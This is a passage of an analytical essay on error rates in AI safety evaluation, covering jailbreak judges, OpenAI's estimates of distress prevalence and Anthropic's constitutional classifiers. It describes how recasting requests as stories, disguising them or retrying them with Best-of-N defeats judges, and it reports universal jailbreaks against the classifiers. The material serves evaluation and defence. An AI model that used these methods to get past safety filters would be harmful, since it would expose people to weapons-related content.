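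| Judge | Harmful answers missed, original | Missed, as stories | Safe answers flagged, original | Flagged, as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |

HarmBench's judge had the largest increase in miss rate, 24 percentage points on stories. The news style doubled that judge's miss rate to 24%, while bulleted lists made little difference to any of the four judges. There were only 50 harmful answers, so each miss adds two percentage points to the rate. The 24-point increase for HarmBench's judge is therefore 12 more misses, which is unlikely to be chance. WildGuard's increase is five more misses, which could more easily be chance.

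The effect on a published score can be large. Suppose two models both give harmful answers 20% of the time, one in the original style and the other as stories. By the formula, HarmBench's judge would report about 35% for the first and 24% for the second. The storytelling model could give harmful answers 42% of the time and still score about 35%. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate changes to a model's outputs can defeat some judges completely.

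A judge may also misjudge responses from one family of models. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) used several models to judge whether others had refused harmful requests. SmolLM2 and GLM-4 counted nearly all the harmful responses from their own families as refusals, including some that ChatGPT-5 did not count as refusals. ChatGPT-5 served as the reference because it agreed closely with human labels, but those labels covered only ten prompts.

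### When judges exaggerate harm

Judge errors can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), by researchers in Munich and Montreal, compares judges with 6,642 human labels. (One passage gives 6,442, but the two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to the higher figure.) The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four open models, either directly or with one of four kinds of attack. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the answers, and people labelled only the ones it flagged. They rated whether the model had complied, rather than whether its instructions would work, on a five-point scale where 3 or more meant harmful.

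Human labelers agreed that 1,437 of the answers StrongREJECT flagged (22%) were harmful, so the other 78% were false positives.

The researchers next tested four other judges, including Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's judge, on a balanced selection of 2,746 labelled answers. The judges' average accuracy was under 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. HarmBench's judge got 45% right on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to direct requests and 58% on those from a larger Gemma model. Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On Llama's answers, the judge JailJudge had an area under the ROC curve between 0.48 and 0.64, depending on the attack.

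The study attributes the failures to three differences between the answers developers use to validate judges and the answers attacks produce. Attacks can distort a model's text, each model has its own way of writing, and some harms, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The comparison with a coin flip is somewhat unfair because StrongREJECT had wrongly rated every harmless answer in the test as harmful. The set therefore contained few of the plain refusals that make up most of a model's responses to attacks. The judges' accuracy on all responses would surely be much higher. As with Facebook's detectors, nobody looked for harm among the answers that StrongREJECT had rated harmless, so we don't know how many harmful answers it missed.

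False alarms do the most damage when an attacker makes many attempts. An attack called Best-of-N may try each request up to 10,000 times, and evaluators commonly count it as successful if the judge flags any of the answers. If a model always answers safely and the judge has a false positive rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

If a judge has a false positive rate of only 0.1%, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one safe answer to a request is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. With that many attempts, a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on nearly every request. In practice the chance would still rise, but more slowly, because a judge's errors on similar answers are not independent.

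To correct for this, the researchers multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision. In their main example, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks but the lowest corrected rate. This can happen because a hypothetical attack with a reported rate of 90% and a judge precision of 20% has a corrected rate of 18%, while one with a reported rate of 50% and a precision of 60% has a corrected rate of 30%.

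The correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers the judge missed. That would also require dividing by the judge's recall. If the judge caught only 75% of harmful answers, the 18% would become 24%. Without StrongREJECT's recall, the corrected rates may be too low.

The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged answers to each request rather than stopping at the first. If each flagged answer independently has a 20% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one of ten is harmful is 89%.

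Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes. On answers that all the other judges misclassified, the remaining judge's accuracy could be as low as 17%.

Judges can also miss the same kinds of harmful answers. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) disguised harmful requests in 21 ways and used seven judges to assess four models' Chinese-language responses. Two of the disguises lowered the recall of all seven judges, and those two also led to harmful answers most often, in about 91% and 70% of the responses with a clear label. A vote among the judges would therefore probably have understated harm most where it was most common, although the reference labels came mostly from other language models, with experts checking a sample.

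### One judge with twelve sets of instructions

The same judge can give quite different results if an evaluator rewords its instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge six models' answers to 400 HarmBench requests. Zhang wrote 12 prompts for the judge, all with the same definition of harm. In half of them, Zhang asked the judge to check each claim in an answer separately, and in the other half to assess the answer as a whole. Within each half, some prompts described the judge as an expert and others did not, and Zhang worded each combination three ways.

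DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the judge's prompt, while GPT-4.1's varied by only about two points. Most of the variation came from rewording rather than from the two planned differences between prompts. In one pair of prompts that both asked for claim-by-claim checks, DeepSeek's rate was 15.3% when the prompt called the judge a "senior AI safety evaluator" and 33.3% when it called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist". The two prompts also had a few other small differences in wording.

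The rankings changed less. Zhang found an average Kendall's tau of 0.89 between them, where 1 means two rankings are identical and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Six models form 15 pairs, so switching prompts reversed the order of slightly less than one pair on average. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt. But GLM-5 had a rate of 7.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 5.8% under one prompt, while the rates were 15.0% and 16.8% under another, so a developer could truthfully claim that either model was safer by choosing the prompt.

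This experiment has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt was right or how many harmful answers each one missed. Sonnet also judged its own answers, which makes its place in the ranking especially doubtful.

Copyright requests made up a quarter of the test and probably caused much of the variation. Their harmful rate varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while no other category's varied by more than 5.4. People can reasonably disagree about whether a paraphrase of a copyrighted text is harmful. For chemical and biological requests, the rate varied by only 4.3 points, but that is still large relative to an average of 5.5%.

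*KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean benchmark of text and images, gives more reason to trust comparisons between models. It scored 12 models with two judges. The average attack success rate on one part of the benchmark was 13.8% when both judges had to agree and 30.9% when either was enough; on the other part, the figures were 19.2% and 37.9%. But the most and least vulnerable models were the same under every rule.

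*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that judges disagreed mostly about the overall level of the scores, and that this disagreement cancelled out when the researchers compared models. Changing the auditor, the model that conducts the test, did affect the comparison.

The formula predicts this result when a judge's error rates are similar for all the models. The result doesn't rule out a case like Model B, because two judges could agree on a wrong ranking if both missed harm written in the same style. Large differences between models will probably appear with most judges, but confirming small ones requires human labels.

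### What two recent evaluations reported about their judges

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, reports that its combination of judges missed 16.4% of harmful answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. These rates are based on 859 human-labelled answers from 12 models. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers, and one person labelled each of the rest.

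In the benchmark's results, eight models gave unsafe answers to 11.08% of plain requests and 18.65% of jailbreaks. These rates are too low for judges with a false positive rate of 37.9%, which would flag 37.9% of answers even if all of them were safe. The false positive rate must therefore have been much lower on the benchmark's answers than on the 859 human-labelled answers, which may have included more difficult cases and fewer plain refusals. The miss rate on the benchmark may also differ from 16.4%, so readers cannot use the two error rates to correct the results.

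Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but consider the judges stable enough for relative grades. They grade a model mainly by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference model. A ratio of 3 or more counts as "Poor", and one between 1.5 and 3 as "Fair". False alarms push these ratios towards 1. With the 90% recall and 10% false positive rate of the earlier example, a model five times as harmful as the reference would get a ratio of about 1.6 and a grade of "Fair".

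Comparisons of the same model with and without jailbreaks could also be distorted if judges miss more harmful answers in one condition than the other. Three of the eight models appeared to give fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. The models may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand them. Maple and colleagues also say the judges may have failed to decode disguised answers, in which case a higher miss rate would partly explain the models' apparent resilience.

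In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) give error rates for individual models. They tested jailbreaks that sought help with weapons or cyberattacks, and people labelled 600 of the responses as harmful or safe. The automated judge missed 58 of the 246 harmful responses (23.6%) and flagged eight of the 354 safe ones (2.3%).

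| Model under test | Harmful answers, by human label | Missed by the judge | Miss rate (95% interval) | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 161 | 37 | 23.0% (17.2–30.1%) | 2 of 67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85 | 21 | 24.7% (16.8–34.8%) | 4 of 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated | 2 of 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 0 | Cannot be calculated | 0 of 100 |

The judge's miss rates for Grok and Gemini were similar, which supports comparing those two models. The models that appeared safest had no confirmed harmful answers, so their miss rates could not be measured. The first round of labelling had found five harmful answers from GPT-5.5, all of which the judge had missed. Reviewers then reread every answer on which the judge and the first labels disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and decided that all five were safe. Changing those five labels moved GPT-5.5's miss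 rate from 100% to undefined.

People read and labelled a random sample of 100 responses to jailbreak attempts from each of GPT-5.5 and Claude. They found none harmful, so the 95% upper bound on the harmful share is about 3% for each model. Because this evidence comes from human labels, the models' apparent safety can't be attributed to the judge missing harm. The evidence covers only these versions, and of the four newer models that the leaderboard compares, only Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the labelled sample.

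The misses also affect the leaderboard's main count. A jailbreak counts as "universal" if the judge finds that it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one area, such as chemical weapons. If misses were spread evenly over the requests, a jailbreak would have to work about 98% of the time to reach an expected score of 75% at the overall error rates. One that really worked on 90% of requests would score about 69% and usually fall short. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted successful jailbreaks.

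### What an evaluation should publish about its judge

An evaluation should report the judge's miss rate and false positive rate, measured on answers from each model in the comparison. If it compares plain requests with attacks, it needs separate rates for the two. It should also give the numbers of harmful and safe human-labelled answers used to calculate each rate. Those answers should include some that the judge passed as safe.

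Zhang also recommends publishing the judge's exact instructions. MLCommons withholds them out of a reasonable concern that developers could tune their models to score well with the judge. But readers who can't rerun a judge depend more on its published error rates.

Small samples can still make it unclear which of two models is safer. Suppose people found 50 harmful answers from each model, and the judge missed five of the 50 from each. Both miss rates would be 10%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 22%. If the judge raised no false alarms and the published harmful rates were 3.6% for the first model and 3.0% for the second, the true rates could be about 3.7% and 3.8%, which would reverse their order.

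## ChatGPT conversations about psychosis and suicide: measuring a rare event with an imperfect detector

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. Benchmark judges are usually applied to answers to prompts chosen because they were likely to cause trouble, whereas a detector looking for people in distress in ChatGPT's ordinary traffic may find one relevant message in 10,000. When relevant messages are that rare, a false positive rate of 0.01% can roughly double the estimate.

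### The published estimates

The shares in the table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the user shares into numbers of people, based on about 800 million weekly users.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
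| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicidal thinking have different definitions. The user share covers only explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the message share covers explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. The three groups of people also overlap, so adding them would count some users more than once. None of the figures is a count of diagnoses.

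OpenAI says the numbers come from an initial analysis and may change materially. In a footnote, it explains that its detection system has to trade precision against recall, so getting useful recall means accepting some false positives. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where "even a highly accurate test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones".

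A test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 would need a false positive rate below about 0.01% to flag fewer healthy people than sick ones. Published detectors have much higher rates. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter for mental health crises caught 96.2% of the psychosis cases in its test and wrongly flagged about 1% of the other items. On the test set, 94% of its flags were correct, but only about 1% would be correct at a prevalence of one in 10,000. It would also flag about 1% of all messages, a hundred times the share that OpenAI reported. The filter would probably raise fewer false alarms on requests for recipes or computer code than on its test items, but its false positive rate would have to be more than a hundred times lower to produce a figure like OpenAI's.

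### Correcting the flagged share

The formula for a judge's observed rate also applies to a detector in production:

flagged share = true prevalence × recall + (1 − true prevalence) × false positive rate

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides leaves true prevalence × (recall − false positive rate) on the right. Dividing by the bracket gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

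Rogan and Gladen showed in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978) that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence, and they set out the correction for medical screening. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models that judge other models.

OpenAI did not publish its detector's recall or false positive rate, so the error rates in the next example are hypothetical. Suppose a detector flags 0.010% of messages, or 100 in a million, and catches 80% of the messages that show signs of psychosis or mania.

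| False positive rate | False alarms per million messages | Real cases flagged | Real cases missed | True prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 25 | 0.0125% |
| 0.005% | 50 | 50 | about 12 | about 0.006% |
| 0.009% | 90 | 10 | 2 or 3 | about 0.001% |

Raising the false positive rate by 0.009 percentage points reduces the estimate by a factor of ten. Recall has a smaller effect. With no false positives, a recall of 40% instead of 80% would double the estimate to 0.025%. With 80% recall and a false positive rate of about 0.002%, false positives would equal misses, and the flagged share would be correct by chance.

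*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, a paper about a system at Pinterest, recommends applying the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. For a measured prevalence of 0.01%, that is one false alarm in 100,000 harmless messages. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below this level would take about 300,000 harmless messages with no false alarms. It is also difficult to tell a false positive rate of 0.005% from one of 0.009%, because a test on 100,000 harmless messages would produce about five false alarms at the lower rate and nine at the higher, and chance could easily reverse those counts.

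If the estimated false positive rate is higher than the flagged share, the formula gives a negative prevalence, which means at least one input is wrong. The formula also fails when a detector flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check AI agents handling transactions, points out that no correction can recover the true prevalence in that case. A detector with low recall might flag nothing even if there were many real cases.

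It is often easier to have people read a sample of the flagged messages and measure precision directly:

true prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

Reviewers could estimate precision to within about three percentage points by reading 1,000 flagged messages, without having to measure a tiny false positive rate. Recall would still be hard to measure because, in the first row of the table, the detector misses only 25 cases per million messages. Reviewers would have to read about 40,000 unflagged messages to find one.

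*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) takes a related approach to finding pregnancies in police reports of car crashes. It applies the correction only within a group of reports where the apparent prevalence of pregnancy is about a thousand times higher than in the whole collection. This makes the result much less sensitive to false positives, but the error rates measured in that group do not show how many cases lie outside it.

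OpenAI's estimates may already include a correction of this kind. They may also come partly from people or models labelling a random sample, as Facebook's figures for views of hate speech did. Correcting the estimates again would make them less accurate, so the low values in the table are not evidence that OpenAI overestimated. The table does show why readers need the error rates, or an account of how OpenAI allowed for them, to judge a figure like 0.01%.

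### From messages to users

False positives can also inflate estimates of the number of users affected, because a single flagged message may be enough to count someone for the whole week. If each user sends 20 messages a week and the detector wrongly flags 0.005% of harmless messages at random, about 0.1% of users would have at least one message wrongly flagged. At 800 million users, that is 800,000 people, more than the 560,000 implied by OpenAI's figure for psychosis and mania.

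In practice, false alarms would probably cluster among fewer users. A novelist working on a story about a delusional character, for example, might trigger dozens. Recall per user also improves when a user sends several relevant messages. A detector that catches 80% of relevant messages would catch at least one out of three 99% of the time, provided its errors were independent.

*Catching One in Five* therefore warns against combining error rates with flagged shares measured in different units. Correcting the 0.07% would require the detector's error rates for a user's whole week, which could be very different from those for single messages.

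### Two ways to miss a bad reply

OpenAI also estimated that its updated model gave 65% fewer undesired replies than the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5 in difficult mental health conversations in production, with a similar fall for suicide and self-harm. A reply is undesired if it does not fully comply with OpenAI's taxonomies, which are its written guides to how the model should behave.

This count can miss a bad reply in two ways. The detector may fail to flag a conversation in which the user is in distress, so the reply is never graded. Or the detector may flag the conversation, but the person or model grading the reply wrongly marks it as acceptable.

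Suppose 1,000 conversations a day involve a user in distress, and the detector finds 800 of them. The old model replies badly in 200 of those 800 and the new one in 70, a fall of 65%. In the 200 conversations the detector misses, the signs of distress are subtle, and each model replies badly in 100. The measured fall of 65% is correct for the detected conversations, but the total number of bad replies falls from 300 to 170, or by 43%.

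The grader's misses can also distort the comparison between models. If the new model's bad replies sound more caring and the grader misses a larger share of them, the measured reduction in bad replies will be too large. If the grader misses the same share for both models, the percentage reduction will be right, but the counts of bad replies will be too low.

There is some reason to suspect that the model and the detector miss the same conversations. OpenAI uses its taxonomies both to train the model and to track its performance, so both could miss a form of distress that the taxonomies leave out. OpenAI said in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published two months before the estimates, that it had failed to block some content, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity. That classifier blocks replies, and OpenAI may have used a different one for its estimates.

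OpenAI published how much the rate of undesired replies fell, but not the rate before or after. A 65% fall could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, so outsiders cannot calculate how many people still received an undesired reply.

### Why the test scores do not fill the gap

OpenAI did publish absolute scores for its offline tests. The new model behaved as desired in 92% of more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, compared with 27% for the previous GPT-5 model. For self-harm and suicide, the scores were 91% and 77%. Clinicians separately compared the new model's replies with those of the older GPT-4o. The table compares the three kinds of evidence.

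| Topic | Fall in undesired replies in production | Non-compliant replies on the hard tests | Fall in undesired replies against GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | From 73% to 8% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | From 23% to 9% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | From 50% to 3% | 42% |

OpenAI chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad replies, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Multiplying the 8% failure rate by the 560,000 people, which gives about 45,000, therefore does not reliably estimate how many of them get a bad reply each week.

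To convert a test score into a production rate, an analyst would need to know how common such hard cases are and how the model handles easier ones. Suppose the model replies badly to 8% of hard conversations and 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.65% if 2% of real conversations about distress are hard, and 3.5% if 40% are. The analyst also can't work back from the overall rate to the test score, because many combinations of easy and hard conversations would produce the same overall rate.

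Choosing cases on which earlier models failed can also exaggerate progress. Imagine two equally good models that each reply badly 10% of the time, at random. On a test made up entirely of cases where the first model replied badly, those replies score 0% and the second model's replies score about 90%. The effect in OpenAI's tests was presumably smaller, since the August model still passed 27% of the mental health cases, but it could account for part of the jump to 92%. The production figures and the clinicians' ratings suggest that the improvement was real, though they give different estimates of its size.

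### When clinicians disagree

Pairs of clinicians reached the same verdict on whether a reply was desirable 71–77% of the time. To see what that could mean for the labels, suppose every reply has a correct verdict and each clinician independently gives it with probability a. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong, so:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

If clinicians agree 71% of the time, a is about 82%, and if they agree 77% of the time, a is about 87%. On these assumptions, a single clinician's label would be wrong 13–18% of the time, which is more often than the new model failed on the hard tests. Errors of that size could not plausibly explain a jump from 27% to 92%, but they make it hard to tell whether a model that scores 92% is really at 87% or 97%.

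A panel of clinicians reduces labeling errors when those errors are random. If three independent clinicians were each right 85% of the time, their majority vote would be right about 94% of the time. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) suggests that much of the disagreement between clinicians is not random. Three psychiatrists rated 360 model replies using a shared rubric, and their intraclass correlation, a measure of consistency on which 1 is perfect, was only 0.09–0.30. They disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. In interviews, each described a coherent clinical approach, but their approaches differed, including on how directive a chatbot should be. A larger panel would not settle this kind of disagreement, so someone would have to decide which approach the labels should follow.

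Other clinicians were more consistent in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), reaching a reliability of about 0.77 when they assessed simulated conversations with a rubric called VERA-MH. Neither study's score is on the same scale as OpenAI's percentages, but the two studies together suggest that agreement depends heavily on the rubric and on who applies it.

OpenAI's figure of 71–77% measures how often clinicians agreed about the model's replies. It doesn't show how often they agree that a user is in distress, which is the judgement behind the prevalence estimates. When signs of distress are this rare, reviewers can agree on almost every message and still produce very different estimates. If one reviewer finds signs of psychosis in one message in 10,000, and another finds them in the same messages plus one more in every 10,000, they agree on 99.99% of messages, but the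 second reviewer's estimate of prevalence is double the first's (0.02% compared with 0.01%).

Definitions have a similar effect. epocrates, a medical information service, describes a study of mental health conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The study used a conservative definition and a broader one, which also captured conversations that touched on mental health but included no request for guidance and did not centre on an identifiable person.

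### Risk that only shows over time

Even an accurate detector will miss some cases if it evaluates each message separately. A question about medication can look ordinary unless the reader knows that the same user described feeling hopeless the day before. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a related weakness, that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It was also studying how to make the safeguards work across separate conversations.

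OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the system that followed, in which a model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier signs of serious risk for ChatGPT to use in later conversations. OpenAI keeps the summaries for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns. In its own tests of difficult cases, safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. In tests across several conversations with GPT-5.5 Instant, they improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI gave no starting rates, so these percentages do not show how many risky cases ChatGPT still handles badly.

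Outside tests have also found misses. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In August 2026 it reported that newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, but still sometimes helped with creative writing when details suggested that the user was writing about their own suicide. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) quotes the group's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, as saying that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such tasks. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic, but many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these results are not production rates either.

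Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, tested the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents of teenage users. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, alerts about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders often came late or not at all. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after a parent links an account, and that most of the testing may have finished by then. Common Sense Media said that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alerts. The test shows that misses occur, but it used little more than a dozen accounts, too few for a useful estimate of the miss rate.

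### Newer figures

OpenAI has since published more test results but apparently no new estimate of prevalence. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that OpenAI's newer models followed safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) announced an open benchmark that more than 80 licensed experts helped develop. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* reports that 28.3% of the benchmark's 1,215 synthetic conversations are emergencies and that the mix of topics does not match their frequency in ChatGPT.

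In August 2026, NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) still used the October 2025 share of 0.15%, which it applied to 900 million weekly users to get over 1.35 million people. By September, OpenAI was reporting more than a billion weekly users, which would raise the figure to over 1.5 million. Both figures assume that the share stayed the same as the number of users grew. If OpenAI repeated the estimate with a detector that could connect signs across conversations, the share might rise even if users were no more distressed than before.

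## Classifiers that block weapons-related answers: false alarms measured in use, misses measured by attack

OpenAI's distress detector had to find messages so rare in ordinary traffic that false alarms could have outnumbered them. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are presumably rarer still. Developers of the filters that block such help measure false alarms on real users, but they measure misses by having people attack the filter. In January 2026 Anthropic reported that its newest filter refused 0.05% of queries in a month of traffic, and that about 198,000 attempts to defeat it had produced one serious breach. The refusal figure is close to a false positive rate, but no simple formula converts the attack result into a false negative rate.

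### How Anthropic tested its 2025 classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes classifiers that filter content about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. Claude, Anthropic's model, uses the list to write many example prompts and answers in different languages and styles, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. In the 2025 version, one classifier read the user's prompt and another read Claude's answer.

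For the automated test, Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts. They succeeded 86% of the time against Claude alone and 4.4% of the time against Claude with the classifiers. The 4.4% describes the whole system, because Claude refused 14% of the prompts on its own. Of the 8,600 prompts that Claude alone would have answered, the classifiers missed about 440, or 5.1%.

If the 10,000 prompts were independent, the margin of error on the 4.4% would be about ±0.4 percentage points. Many of them presumably shared a method of attack, so the real margin is probably wider. The rate also depends on the mix of methods Anthropic chose.

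Anthropic measured false alarms on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system, a practice known as red-teaming. Over two months, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. They were looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would work on all ten, and none of them found one.

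However, the reassuring result from human attackers came from an earlier prototype that refused too many harmless queries to be practical. The low refusal rate was measured on a later version. Anthropic reported that this version was about as robust as the prototype on synthetic tests, which are weaker evidence than another round of human attacks.

A public demonstration in February 2025 provided some of that evidence. Its 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

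### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes three newer designs. The first replaces the two separate classifiers with one that reads an answer together with the prompt. The second adds a smaller classifier that needs less computation and passes only suspicious exchanges to the larger one. In the final design, the first stage is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the internal activations Claude already computes as it writes.

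The researchers ran the final design on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, in which a filter records its verdicts without acting on them. The filter would have refused 0.05% of queries. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the same design and found one "high-risk vulnerability", which the paper defines as an attack that gets answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They found no attack that got answers to all eight.

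| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, answered all eight | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Refusals in production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for the exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

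Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, calls the 0.05% an 87% drop from the original system. The baseline is the 0.38% from 2025, which was an increase in refusals measured on a small sample of conversations. The 0.073% in the table's first row, from the researchers' own implementation of the older design, is a closer comparison and makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate designs refused fewer queries than the final one, whose main advantage over them is that it needs much less computation.

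The evidence that the final design is also the most robust is weak. If its true rate of vulnerabilities per attempt were the same as in the first row, red-teamers would find 3.7 in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. At the rate in the third row, they would find one or none almost half the time. These calculations treat attempts as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

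### What ordinary traffic reveals about each error

The flag rate on ordinary traffic is a good estimate of the false positive rate because nearly all the traffic is harmless. Suppose ten in every million exchanges are real attempts to get help with weapons, and a classifier flags 500 of the million. At least 490 of those flags are false, so the false positive rate is between about 0.049% and 0.050%, close to the flag rate of 0.050%.

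| Real attempts caught | False alarms | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 490 | 0.049% | 0% |
| 5 of 10 | 495 | 0.0495% | 50% |
| 0 of 10 | 500 | 0.050% | 100% |

The flag rate is 0.05% in every row. That determines the false positive rate to within a thousandth of a percentage point, but the miss rate could be anything. If real attempts were much more common, some of the flags would be correct and the false positive rate would be lower. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues count all refused queries, so it is best read as an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate.

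Finding the misses would again mean searching the unflagged exchanges, where reviewers might not recognise a well-disguised request. Neither of Anthropic's accounts reports a miss rate on real misuse. They instead report results from attacks by paid experts, volunteers and other models.

### Why the rule of three does not apply to red-teaming

Red-teaming found no universal jailbreak in 198,000 attempts, but the rule of three can't be used to conclude from this that at most one attempt in 66,000 would succeed. The rule assumes that the attempts are independent random draws from the population of interest, and red-teaming attempts are not independent, random, or drawn from that population.

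Attempts are not independent, because one person may send thousands of variations on a single idea. A red-teamer who automates the process could double the number of attempts, which would halve the bound while adding little information. The count also depends partly on the classifier. To exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes, Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whom the classifier refused more than 5% of the time. This would also have excluded any attacker who rarely triggered the classifier.

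Skill matters far more than the number of attempts. Participants in the reward programme made 569,000 attempts on the third design in the table and found no universal jailbreak. The rule of three would put the success rate below one in 190,000. But expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that design, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that participants on a public red-teaming platform made 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons from the model. Reviewers checked a sample and confirmed no harmful answers that OpenAI's monitor would have let through. But the UK AI Security Institute, which knew details of the safeguards that ordinary attackers would not, found a jailbreak that got past every layer. OpenAI said it was patching the flaw and that in practice it would have banned anyone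 developing such an attack.

Attackers also learn during a test. A bound calculated after the first five days of Anthropic's public demonstration would have looked excellent, but four people got through in the next two. Once somebody finds a universal jailbreak, they can reuse and share it, so later attempts may succeed nearly 100% of the time until the developer fixes the weakness. After the fix, the test result describes a system that no longer exists.

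Recorded attacks avoid some of these problems because every classifier is tested on the same prompts. Cunningham and colleagues tested their probes on about 7,000 recorded exchanges, and the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. But the attackers could not adapt their prompts to the new probe. The researchers also counted an attack as stopped if the probe flagged the answer at any point, even near the end, which they acknowledge may understate the success rate.

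Hours of effort are a more meaningful measure than number of attempts, and Cunningham and colleagues report both. The only serious breach of the final design took 30 hours to find. But an hour of a beginner's effort tests a system less than an hour of an expert's. Between the earlier and later rounds, the researchers also changed the rewards, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants sample questions, so these changes may explain part of the difference in results between designs.

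### What repeated attempts do to a miss rate

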